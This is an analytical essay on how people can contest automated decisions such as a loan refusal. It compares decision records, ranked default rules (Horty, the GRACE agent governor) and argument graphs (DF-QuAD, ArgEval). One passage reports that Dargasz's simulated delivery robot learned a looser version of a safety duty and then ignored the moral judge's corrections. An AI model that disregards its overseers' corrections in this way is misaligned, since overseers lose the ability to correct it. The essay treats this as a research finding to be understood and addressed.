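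Another option is to make the models agree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests an algorithm called Reconcile and finds that it quickly makes models' predictions almost identical. A bank that uses it should still keep a record of the original disagreement, because agreement doesn't prove that the shared prediction is right about a particular person.

### What the bank must have recorded

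The applicant can't use any of this evidence if the bank didn't keep the relevant information. According to Brandes, a decision record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. Brandes lists ten questions that a record should answer, because without each answer at least one of these four tasks would be impossible. The table applies the questions to the loan. Its last column assumes a log that stores only the inputs, the score, the result and the time.

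| Question | Answer for the loan refusal | Does the log answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The applicant claimed to qualify for a loan | Partly |
| Why was the claim not already settled? | Nobody could know whether she would repay | No |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her income, time in her job and two missed payments, with their sources | Partly: values without sources |
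| Who or what decided? | The bank's formula, with its version number | No |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Lend above 0.50; her score was 0.46 | Partly: the score only |
| What was the result, and what is its scope and duration? | Refusal of this application only | Partly: the result only |
| What does the result not establish? | That she is unreliable, or would fail to repay | No |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Both missed payments are hers, and her other details are correct | No |
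| Can someone derive the decision again? | Yes, with the file and the formula | No, unless the bank kept that version of the formula |
| On what grounds, and where, can she challenge it? | Wrong data or new evidence, sent to a named reviewer | No |

The eighth answer would show her that she needs to check whose payments they are. The second answer can include the 38–62 split, much as one of Brandes's invented records includes a two-to-one split among annotators over a label.

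Organisations don't necessarily give useful answers when a form asks for them. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had published after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that. One platform filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty". None included a way to challenge the decision, but platforms only have to include that in the letter to the user, not in the public version. The sample is small, and lenders may do better or worse. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked its coding.

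A record can be accurate even if the decision was wrong. If the bank counted two missed payments, its record should list both, so that the applicant can find the mistake. If the bank edited the record after her complaint, it would destroy her evidence. One of Brandes's automatic checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. American courts let a public agency elaborate on its original reasons but not add new ones. A bank held to that standard could explain how it reached 0.46, but if she disproved a missed payment, it could not then claim that it had also had doubts about her employer.

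### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote observe that developers and deployers must show that a model is reliable, while the decision subject must detect the error in her own case. Under Theorem 5, she must also prove her true inputs, which can be difficult. The applicant would have to prove that she never owed money to a creditor she had never heard of, whereas the bank could ask the creditor for the debtor's date of birth.

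It would be fairer if each side supplied the evidence it can most easily obtain. If she specifically denies that a debt is hers, the bank should have to confirm the debt or remove it. The bank can reasonably expect her to provide the hospital letter, but it is better placed to study whether people who miss payments while in hospital later default. Only the bank can train alternative models, so it should produce the split.

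Individuals are at the greatest disadvantage when the evidence is in other people's cases. Stewart describes the American employment regulator's $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup in 2023 over hiring software that filtered out older applicants. The regulator could show this because it examined results across many applicants, which a single rejected applicant couldn't have done.

### Gaming, privacy and cost

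People who learn how a model works may adjust their details to get the result they want. Huang and Grote add that privileged people can do this more easily, which may deepen inequality. The danger is smaller when someone challenges a past decision, because the relevant facts are already fixed and the bank can check them.

What-if access could still reveal the model. The applicant knows her score, so she could work out the bank's entire formula with only three more queries, each changing one input. Limiting the number of queries therefore does little to protect a simple model. The bank could instead answer only "approved" or "refused", which is all she needs for Theorem 5.

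For complicated models, a limit also helps protect other people's private information, but it makes a person less likely to find the evidence she needs. Huang and Grote would balance the two according to what is at stake. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could do the testing in high-risk fields, which would restrict access without making the person rely on the deployer's word.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training extra models and answering every submission could be expensive. The bank could build one set of models and reuse it for all applicants. Fitting 200 short formulas would take little computing, though retraining a very large model 200 times might not be feasible. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a deployer can't support contestation, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

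Critics object that requiring software to be open to testing demands more of it than of human decision-makers. Stewart answers that software repeats a decision across thousands of cases, can't be cross-examined and gives exact scores that people can test. These are good reasons to allow testing, but they don't settle who should pay for it, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

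### Whether EU law already gives access

Freiesleben and colleagues write that people in the EU "arguably" already have rights to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR, though they omit the "arguably" in their closing discussion. They connect overruling evidence with the right to express a point of view, and read the right to an explanation broadly enough to cover what-if access and multiplicity. They also cite Recital 71, a passage in the preamble under which deployers should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

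Stewart takes almost the opposite view, writing that current frameworks don't let a refused borrower verify her data, test changes or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. This overstates the difficulty of verifying data, since she can already obtain her data and have it corrected. Where Article 22 applies, she can also submit the hospital letter.

Her claim to what-if access is weaker. The EU's top court suggested that a deployer might explain how different data would have changed the result, but that doesn't give her a right to choose what to test. Her claim to information about multiplicity is weaker still, because recitals aren't binding by themselves and Freiesleben and colleagues cite no judgment that requires a deployer to disclose what results other models would have given.

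The AI Act may eventually help. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that it requires companies that develop high-risk systems to report performance for "specific persons", and that they could do this by reporting conflict ratios. They also accept that deployers are not currently required to check the conflict ratio for each person. The reports would go to deployers and authorities rather than to the applicant, and the EU has postponed most of the high-risk requirements. For now, the applicant has no settled right to learn that 38 other models would have given her the loan.

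## Writing the reasons down as ranked rules

The bank's formula has no input for illness, so the applicant can at best use the hospital letter to start a negotiation. If the bank wrote its policy as separate reasons, the letter could count as one more reason, with a definite effect on the result. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for such reasons in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, and researchers have since used it to design software that acts on stated reasons.

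### How the logic works

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, summarise Horty's theory as ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the facts. D contains default rules of the form X → Y, which mean that X is a reason for Y. The symbol < ranks the rules, so R2 < R1 means that R1 has priority when the two clash. The bank could write its policy like this:

- R1: Two or more missed payments in the last two years favour refusal.
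- R2: A steady income favours approval.
- Ranking: R2 < R1.

The facts are that the applicant's file shows two missed payments, that she has a steady income, and that the bank can't both approve and refuse the same application.

The logic then looks for a set of rules that the bank could consistently act on. It tests each possible set as follows:

1. Find the rules that the facts trigger, meaning those whose conditions hold. A conclusion drawn from one rule in the set can also trigger another rule.
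2. Remove any rule whose conclusion contradicts the conclusions of the set.
3. Remove any rule that a higher-ranked triggered rule defeats by supporting the opposite conclusion.

The rules that remain are binding. If they are exactly the rules in the set, Horty calls the set a proper scenario.

The set containing only R1 passes. The facts trigger both rules, but R2 contradicts the refusal and ranks below R1, so only R1 binds. The set containing only R2 fails because R1 defeats R2. The bank can't accept both rules because they contradict each other, and it can't reject both because nothing would then prevent R1 from binding. So the bank must refuse, and it can give as its reason that R1 applied and outranked R2.

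Without the ranking, the set containing only R1 and the set containing only R2 would both pass, leaving the conflict unresolved. Baum and colleagues adopt what Horty calls the disjunctive account, on which the bank ought to act on one set or the other, but nothing determines which. Their software picks one at random, so the loan decision would be random too.

Even a complete ranking can give different answers under different methods of applying it. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) discusses a puzzle about three orders: turn on the heating in winter, don't open the window in winter, and open the window whenever the heating is on. Suppose each order outranks the one before it. Someone who always follows the highest-ranked order that currently applies first keeps the window shut, since the heating isn't on yet. He then turns on the heating and can't obey the last order. Horty's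 test is applied to the whole set at once, and under it he should open the window. An applicant who wants to check the bank's reasoning therefore needs to know the method as well as the rules.

### Denying a fact or adding a rule

The applicant can contest the refusal by denying one of the facts. If the bank removes the namesake's missed payment, only one remains, so R1's condition no longer holds and R2 is the only binding rule. The bank then approves the loan without changing its policy.

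If both payments stay on file, she can propose a new rule:

- R3: A payment missed during a hospital stay favours approval.
- Ranking: R1 < R3.

The hospital letter triggers R3, which defeats R1, so the bank approves the loan. R1's condition still holds, so R1 still defeats R2 even though R3 defeats R1. This leaves R3 as the only binding rule. Oddly, the recorded reason for the loan is that she was in hospital, and her steady income plays no part.

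Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, draw a distinction that shows what is wrong here. Someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly to the situation, while someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not. In the loan case, a hospital stay only makes one missed payment weaker evidence that someone won't repay, and is not itself evidence that she will.

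### A repair that approves the wrong person

The mistake affects the next customer. Suppose he has the same income and time in his job as the applicant but has missed ten payments, one of them while he was in hospital. The facts trigger both R1 and R3, and R3 defeats R1, so the bank approves his loan even though the other nine missed payments had nothing to do with illness.

The table compares the rules with the bank's formula. In the last two rows, the formula leaves out the payment missed in hospital.

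| Case | Rules triggered | Result under the rules | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's file as it stands | R1, R2 | Refusal | 0.46, refusal |
| Namesake's payment removed | R2 | Approval | 0.51, approval |
| Both payments on file, R3 added | R1, R2, R3 | Approval | 0.51, approval |
| Ten missed payments, one in hospital, R3 added | R1, R2, R3 | Approval | 0.11, refusal |

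The formula gets the last case right because leaving out one payment raises the score by only 0.05. A ranking records which of two reasons wins but not by how much, so R3 either defeats R1 completely or has no effect on it. A ranking also doesn't let several weak reasons combine to defeat a stronger one. Knoks and Slavkovik note that philosophers almost universally accept that reasons vary in strength. One response to these limits is to use argument graphs, which give each argument a numerical strength.

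The bank could also keep its ranked rules but write the exception differently, by dropping R3 and changing R1 to "Two or more missed payments, not counting any missed during a hospital stay, favour refusal." The applicant then has only one missed payment that counts, so the new R1 doesn't apply to her, and the bank lends to her because of her steady income. The other customer has nine that count, so the bank refuses him. Whoever writes the rule has to distinguish "this payment shouldn't count" from "this payment favours approval", though a person making a complaint might not notice the difference.

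Another option is to let the ranking depend on the facts. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes a version of Horty's theory with variable priorities, in which reasons determine the order of the rules. The bank could then rank R3 above R1 only for people with no more than one other missed payment. This would also stop the second customer from getting the loan, though the bank would have to justify that cutoff.

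### Learning rules from individual cases

No organisation can foresee every exception, so researchers have looked for ways to build up the rules case by case. Baum and colleagues use a method inspired by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). In their method, when the software does the wrong thing, a "moral judge", who can be a person or another program, reports what it should have done and why. The software adds a rule that links that reason to the correct action, unless it already has one. It then ranks that rule above the rules it had acted on.

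Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of criticism comes naturally to people. The applicant could say, "You should have approved my loan, because I missed that payment while I was in hospital." But the software would turn her complaint into R3 and rank it above R1. Because the update doesn't limit the new priority to cases like hers, the software would then approve the customer with ten missed payments.

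Later corrections may not fix this. If the judge says the bank should have refused the second customer because he missed ten payments, the software adds a rule about ten missed payments and ranks it above R3. Somebody who missed nine payments, one of them while in hospital, would still get a loan. If the judge instead gives "two or more missed payments" as the reason, the software has to rank R1 above R3, although it has already ranked R3 above R1. Each rule would then defeat the other, and the software would have no ground for approving or refusing the loan.

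Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future research. In this example, both of the judge's reports are reasonable, and they conflict only because the rules are too coarse to distinguish the two customers.

Horty's work on legal precedent offers a more cautious way to learn from a case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) presents his reason model, in which a past case consists of its facts, the reason for the decision and the outcome. The judge considered that reason strong enough to outweigh all the facts on the other side in that case. The applicant's approval would therefore establish that a payment missed in hospital outweighs a record of two missed payments, but not that it outweighs a record of ten. The bank could refuse the second customer, who has missed ten, without contradicting itself. But if the bank's software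 labels both records "two or more missed payments", the earlier approval would apply to him too.

### GRACE

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) use ranked rules to control AI agents, which are programs that take actions to pursue a goal. They call their system GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt). They object that most current agents combine their goals and any ethical limits in a single learned policy, which leaves people who want to challenge a decision with no specific part to dispute. Knoks and Slavkovik make a related complaint about agents that learn from rewards: the only justification for such an agent's decision is that "it maximized the reward".

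GRACE separates the two kinds of reasoning. A moral module applies ranked rules to determine which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, selects an action that serves the agent's goal within those limits, and a guard blocks any action that breaks them. A moral advisor criticises the results, and the moral module uses the criticism to revise its rules, much as Baum and colleagues propose.

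The rules concern types of action, such as reporting a risk, rather than single steps, such as dialling a number. Jahn and colleagues point out that people have reasons to respect privacy, but not to produce a particular sequence of text. Each rule contains a blank that the software fills in for the case, so a rule about protecting sensitive information X can become one about protecting this patient's address.

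### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with TherapAI, an invented therapy assistant based on a large language model. They stress that they aren't endorsing a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. The assistant starts with these rules:

- Privacy: If information about a patient is sensitive, protect it.
- Wishes: If a patient expresses an explicit wish, follow it.
- Ranking: privacy < wishes.

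In one scenario, a patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the message triggers the privacy rule, but it doesn't trigger the rule about wishes because he hasn't asked for anything. The moral module therefore permits only actions that protect his location. An effective report to the emergency services would have to reveal where he is, so the assistant does nothing.

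The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module checks whether it had permitted reporting. It hadn't, so the fault lies in its rules and not in the agent's choice. It adds a rule and a priority:

- Harm: If harm is foreseeable, report it.
- Ranking: privacy < harm.

The new rule outranks the privacy rule because that was the only rule the message had triggered.

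In a later scenario, the patient sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule, but reporting the risk also conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked harm against wishes. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the risk or to respect the wish, and the decision-making module must choose. Jahn and colleagues suggest it could consider its therapeutic goal, the real risk that the patient will hurt himself and the chances of a successful intervention. In their example, the module proposes calling to report the risk.

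The harm rule defeats the privacy rule whether or not the assistant makes a report, so the privacy rule applies to neither option. If the assistant chose not to intervene, it could still respect the patient's wish to keep his location private, but no rule would require it to do so. The applicant's steady income disappeared from the reasons for her loan in the same way.

### Who can contest what

Jahn and colleagues claim that the example shows how GRACE lets stakeholders understand, contest and refine an agent's behaviour. They make a good case that it allows refinement. Anyone who can read the rules can see that the privacy rule prevented the report, and the correction is a single line that others can inspect and dispute.

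It is less clear that the patient can contest anything. He doesn't challenge a decision in either scenario. The advisor objects to the assistant's inaction, and the patient might disagree, since in the later scenario he asks the assistant not to intervene. Jahn and colleagues allow a user to act as the advisor, but they also allow an overseer, an expert committee or a system of norms, and the advisor always has the final say. If a bank made its compliance department the advisor, an applicant's objection would change a rule only if that department agreed with her.

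The patient may not receive the reasons either, because telling the patient isn't among the moral module's listed tasks. The module can pass its rules and inferences to the software agent as a justification, but this step is optional. Its stated purpose is to let the agent learn why certain actions are impermissible, because Jahn and colleagues want to avoid a "Kafkaesque" situation for the software.

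The rules also depend on facts that the software must first identify from a patient's message, such as whether a location is sensitive, whether harm is foreseeable or whether he has expressed a wish. This will probably require a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, sometimes wrongly. If a patient writes "this job is killing me" and the classifier labels it a threat of self-harm, the moral module will apply its rules correctly but derive a duty to report him from a false premise.

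GRACE's feedback format is poorly suited to correcting such mistakes. The advisor reports the action taken, the type of action expected and the reason for it. The moral module then attributes the failure either to its own rules or to the other modules. If the bank handled the complaint about the namesake's payment this way, the advisor might report that the bank refused the loan but should have approved it because of the applicant's steady income. The update would rank R2 above R1, and everyone with a steady income would get a loan, however many payments they had missed. A deployer therefore needs a separate way to correct facts, and should check them before changing any rules.

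The explanation is also incomplete when the rules leave a conflict unresolved. The moral module can show why it permitted both reporting the risk and respecting the patient's wish, but a learned component chooses between them, and nothing requires that choice to be explained. The patient might well want to dispute the component's estimate of the risk, which may have determined the choice. Similarly, a bank that hadn't ranked R1 and R2 could truthfully tell the applicant that its policy permitted either result, and then refuse her because refusal was more profitable. The deployer should at least record that the rules didn't settle the case, and refer it to a person who can give a reason for the choice.

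### What the prototypes show

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations of the approach by Dargasz, one for large language models and one for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Dargasz's 2025 thesis reports tests of a reinforcement-learning version in a simulated world where a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them into the water. Others fall in by accident and drown unless the robot pulls them out.

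The robot started with no rules. Over 100 episodes, a moral judge taught it not to push people off the bridge, to rescue people from the water, and to give rescue priority. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered the package every time. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot carried out the rescue each time. Its two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and it pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which Dargasz attributes to the ranking it had learned.

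These results show that software can learn a ranking from feedback and act on it, but not that the ranking is right. Dargasz defends the ranking at least for cases where the judge can't tell how long the drowning person will stay afloat or whether a collision would push the other person in. If the judge did know, a small chance of causing a fall might be acceptable and a near certainty might not, but a fixed ranking treats them alike. The tests also avoided some of the hardest problems, because the simulation gave the robot the morally relevant facts directly and the judge was a program with fixed rules rather than a person who might be inconsistent.

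Dargasz also found that the judge and the robot applied the same duty differently. Under the judge's rules, the duty not to push meant staying off the bridge while someone else was on it. The robot's neural network received a penalty only for pushing someone, so it learned to enter an occupied bridge without causing a collision. The robot ignored the judge's corrections because it already had the rule.

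A loan applicant could have the same problem with "steady income". She might take it to mean two years in the same job, while the bank's software checks for twelve months without a fall in pay. If complaints can only add rules or change their order, she cannot challenge the software's definition.

### Whether people understand the reasons

Jahn and colleagues defer user studies until they have built the full system. They plan to examine whether it can take moral advice from real human overseers and how good its justifications are. They do not mention plans to test whether patients or other decision subjects can use those justifications to challenge a decision.

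An earlier experiment gives some idea of how people react to justifications based on ranked rules. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) invented a robot that shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has a rule to leave the shop with everything and a stronger rule against stealing. It can afford only one item, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If someone asks why it didn't take everything, it replies that doing so would have broken a more important rule. It can then describe the theft this would have required and say which rule it would have broken.

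The robot's rules have weights as well as ranks. Among rules of equal rank, the robot minimises the weighted total of violations, so several small violations can outweigh a larger one. It cannot justify breaking a higher-ranked rule by complying with lower-ranked ones, however many there are. A bank could use a similar method to make ten missed payments count for more than two, as long as it gave the competing rules the same rank.

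The researchers analysed ratings from 89 people recruited online, each of whom read five dialogues with the robot. Some dialogues contained full justifications, while others contained vague replies, for example that the alternative would have broken "more important rules", or the full content in a clumsy translation from logic. People reported a better understanding of what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions with the full version than with either alternative. They also trusted the robot more with the full version than with the clumsy one, but the difference in trust between the full and vague versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The researchers nevertheless count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed for both comparisons.

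People preferred answers that named the rules to vague replies, which resemble a refusal letter that cites "our lending policy". That is encouraging, but the participants only rated their own understanding. The robot's decisions didn't affect them, and nobody asked them to find a bad rule. Someone could rate R3 as very clear without realising that it would approve a customer with ten missed payments.

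A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), describes how people can add and remove the robot's rules in plain English. They can also use the word "suppose" to ask what the robot would have done under a different rule, then decide whether to make the change. A bank could use the same technique to try R3 on other customers' files, which might reveal the problem before the bank lent anyone money.

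The robot ranks every new rule above all the older ones. If the bank did the same, R3 would override even a rule against lending to people under 18. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead show how it would behave with the new rule at different ranks and ask which is best. They also want to stop malicious users from changing the rules, perhaps by letting only trusted people remove them and making some moral rules permanent. A bank would need similar protection against customers who just wanted to delete R1. But if the bank alone decides whom to trust, an applicant who proposes a better rule has no way to make the bank consider it.

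## Setting out the arguments in a graph that can be challenged

An argument graph is a network of arguments that attack or support one another. Unlike a ranking of rules, it gives each argument a numerical strength, which software adjusts to account for the arguments that attack or support it. The study of such networks is called computational argumentation, and some researchers in the field think it is the best way to make automated decisions contestable.

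### How a graph produces a decision

Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a graph. The claim "Grant the loan" has a base score of 0.5. "The applicant has missed two payments" (0.8) attacks the claim, and "She has a steady income" (0.6) supports it. The bank lends if the claim's final strength is above 0.5.

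Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate the final strength. One of the most common is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which dates from 2016. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, set it out in full. For an argument with base score v₀, it works as follows:

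1. Combine the strengths of the attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into one number: vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). If there are no attackers, vₐ is 0.
2. Combine the supporters into vₛ in the same way.
3. If vₐ is larger, the strength is v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ). If vₛ is larger, it is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ). If they are equal, it stays at v₀.

The software starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works up to the claim. In the loan graph, vₐ is 0.8 and vₛ is 0.6, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the bank refuses the loan.

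The applicant now adds an argument with a strength of 0.5, "One of these payments belongs to a namesake", which attacks the argument about missed payments. The strength of the missed-payments argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The strength of the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.60, and the bank lends. Her steady income still counts towards the result, whereas it dropped out of the reasons when she used a ranked rule about her hospital stay.

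### Who sets the scores

DF-QuAD doesn't specify how to choose the score for her objection, which is 0.5 here. With the other scores fixed, she gets the loan only if her objection scores more than 0.25. The table shows the results with other numbers.

| Missed payments | Steady income | Her objection | Missed payments after the objection | Strength of "Grant the loan" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
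| 0.8 | 0.6 | None | 0.80 | 0.40 | Refusal |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Approval |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | Refusal |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.475 | Refusal |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | Approval |

In the fourth row, the bank gives her objection the same 0.5 but still refuses her, because it scored the other arguments less favourably. If the bank sets all the scores, it can let anyone add arguments and still decide every case as it likes.

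A score is also an odd way to deal with a question of fact. The payment either is hers or isn't, so a score of 0.5 reflects only the bank's uncertainty, which it could resolve by asking the creditor. If the creditor confirms what she says, her objection should score 1. But the argument about missed payments then falls to 0, so the payment she did miss no longer counts either.

The bank can avoid this by giving each missed payment its own argument, with a score of 0.55. Two of these combine to 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80, so the claim scores 0.40 and the original refusal stands. Proof that one payment isn't hers leaves a single attacker of 0.55, and the claim rises to 0.525. If the hospital letter then attacks the remaining argument at strength 0.5, the claim rises to about 0.66.

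This version also works for the customer who missed ten payments, one of them while in hospital, whom the ranked rules had wrongly approved. His other nine missed payments still combine to more than 0.99, so his claim has a strength of about 0.30 and the bank refuses him. The graph has a different weakness, because the combined attack can never exceed 1. A customer with the same income and five missed payments would score 0.31, and one with ten would score 0.30, even if the bank considers the second a much worse risk.

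### The case for argument graphs

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) set out a research programme for systems that people can challenge in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. They argue that such a system must be able to explain its decisions and correct whatever a challenger successfully disputes. The challenger also needs grounds for the objection, and the two sides need a way to interact. They think computational argumentation suits all of this because researchers already use it to explain models, conduct dialogues and revise stored knowledge.

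They illustrate the programme with a lender whose rules give loans to people in continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. A refused applicant can challenge the result by showing that her employer encouraged her to take a break for training. If she sees the rules, she can also challenge the reasoning, for example as biased against people who take parental leave. A bank manager or regulator might object to the definition itself, without referring to a particular applicant. The lender could then fix the problem by adding exceptions for training and parental leave.

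If an applicant learns only that career breaks lowered her score, she can't tell that the lender treats every break as an interruption of employment, which is the step she needs to challenge.

Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to the inputs as trivial, since correcting an input doesn't require changing the model. That is true from an engineer's point of view, but the namesake's payment is an input, and getting it removed is the applicant's best chance of a loan. An argument graph would help her only if it showed where each fact came from.

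This position paper acknowledges that researchers still have to provide evidence for its main claim by building complete systems. Many of the later systems come from the same group at Imperial College London, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Finding weights that change the result

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) turns contestation into a mathematical problem. Each attack and support in the graph has a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of an argument's strength reaches its target. Someone specifies the strength she wants the claim to have, and the software looks for weights that produce it.

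Changing the weights cannot produce every strength. The software finds the highest possible strength by giving every support a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0. In the original loan graph, this produces 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Giving the attack a weight of 1 and the support a weight of 0 produces the lowest possible strength, which is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Yin and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for every strength between these two limits if the strength formula is continuous.

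Their algorithm finds the weights step by step. Suppose both weights in the loan graph start at 1, the claim's strength is 0.40 and the target is 0.56.

1. The software changes each weight very slightly and measures the effect on the claim. The effect per unit of weight is −0.4 for the attack and +0.3 for the support.
2. It multiplies these effects by a step size, here 0.5, and adds the results to the weights. The attack's weight falls to 0.8, while the support's weight can't go above 1. The claim's strength is now 0.48.
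3. It repeats the process. The attack's weight falls to 0.6, and the claim reaches 0.56.

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, using 100 graphs of each size. They always set the target halfway between the highest and lowest possible strengths. The algorithm reached the target every time, in less than 1.5 seconds on average, although it occasionally had to restart from different weights.

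This is a good solution for their main example, a film recommender. If a user thinks a film deserves 0.3 when the system rates it at 0.827, the system should adjust to the user's taste. A loan is different, because nearly every refused applicant would like a higher score, and wanting one isn't a reason for the bank to change its weights. The output could still help an applicant see what she has to argue. In the loan graph, she would need to persuade the bank to reduce the weight on missed payments below 0.75.

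The bank could also use the algorithm against her. After her objection raises the claim to 0.60, the bank could restore the refusal by cutting the weight on her steady income to 0.5, which lowers the claim to 0.45. The new graph would still accurately describe how the bank reached its decision. To prevent this, the bank should set the weights before it sees her objection and record any later change.

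In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using argument graphs to rank competing options, such as treatments, instead of recommending just one. They want the ranking to stay stable when the evidence or weights change slightly, but say it is unclear whether existing formulas ensure this.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

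Someone has to write the arguments and choose their scores. Freedman and colleagues give both jobs to a large language model. Their system checks whether a claim is true, in three stages:

1. The language model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those.
2. In separate prompts, it rates how convincing each argument is, which provides the base scores.
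3. DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

In one of their examples, a user corrects a verdict that a true claim is false. The model had given the argument against the claim a base score of 0.9. The user notices faulty reasoning in the argument and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true.

The researchers compared this method with asking a model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and asking it to reason step by step. They used 500 claims from each of three collections, covering common misconceptions, questions that require several reasoning steps, and medicine. The method was about as accurate as step-by-step reasoning. On the misconceptions, the best version of the method with a model called Mixtral was right 81% of the time, against 77% for the best alternative. On the medical claims, the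 best version with GPT-4o was right 83% of the time, against 85% when GPT-4o was asked directly.

In the better versions, the language model also gave the claim itself a base score before considering any arguments, and users can't readily dispute that score. Accuracy usually fell when the claim instead started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments could move it. For GPT-4o on the medical claims, accuracy fell to between 74% and 76%.

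The claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" shows how much this starting score can contribute. Its supporting argument scored 0.85, its attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. Starting from 0.5, the same arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. A user can overwrite the starting score, but no argument in the graph explains it.

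Freedman and colleagues also prove that DF-QuAD has two properties that they associate with contestability. Raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and neither does adding such an argument. Making either change with an argument on the other side never raises the claim's strength. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks. The applicant's objection is on the claim's side because it attacks an argument that attacks the claim.

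These guarantees are useful because they mean an edit can't backfire. But Freedman and colleagues also promise in their introduction that an edit will have a "measurable effect", and the proof for DF-QuAD doesn't establish this. Suppose the loan graph also contained the argument "The applicant is under 18", with a strength of 1. The combined attack would then be 1 whether or not she had missed any payments, so disproving the missed payments would leave the claim at 0.30. That is reasonable in this example, but it would be less so if a language model had given a score of 1 to a weak argument. Freedman and colleagues note that another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions of both properties.

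### Changing one case or every case

Freedman and colleagues' system builds a new graph for each claim, so correcting one graph does not affect the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call this local contestability. Their system, ArgEval, is designed for global contestability, in which a correction to one case carries over to others.

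The researchers tested ArgEval on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model extracted the possible treatments from four sets of clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine of them. For each treatment, the model built a general graph of arguments for and against, with a base score for each argument and a condition for when it applies. For instance, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of physical functioning.

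When a new patient arrives, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The software then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and uses DF-QuAD to score each treatment.

The researchers created 360 short patient descriptions by combining values for age, physical functioning, a genetic marker, tumour location and sex. They included sex as a distraction, because it shouldn't normally affect the choice of treatment. They used rules that an oncologist had informed and reviewed to label each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels. The main measure was the share of treatment scores that fell in the right range for their label.

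Dejl and colleagues compared ArgEval with a plain language model and with a version of Freedman and colleagues' method that builds new graphs for each patient. They tested all three using two language models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

| Method | Match with gpt-oss-20b | Match with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New graphs for each patient, four versions | 84.3% to 86.8% | 82.2% to 86.2% |
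| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.3% to 84.9% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

ArgEval's best version slightly outperformed everything else, but its worst was right less than half the time. The researchers suggest that the worst version did so badly because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. ArgEval also took much less computation to run, since even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the plain model's shortest run.

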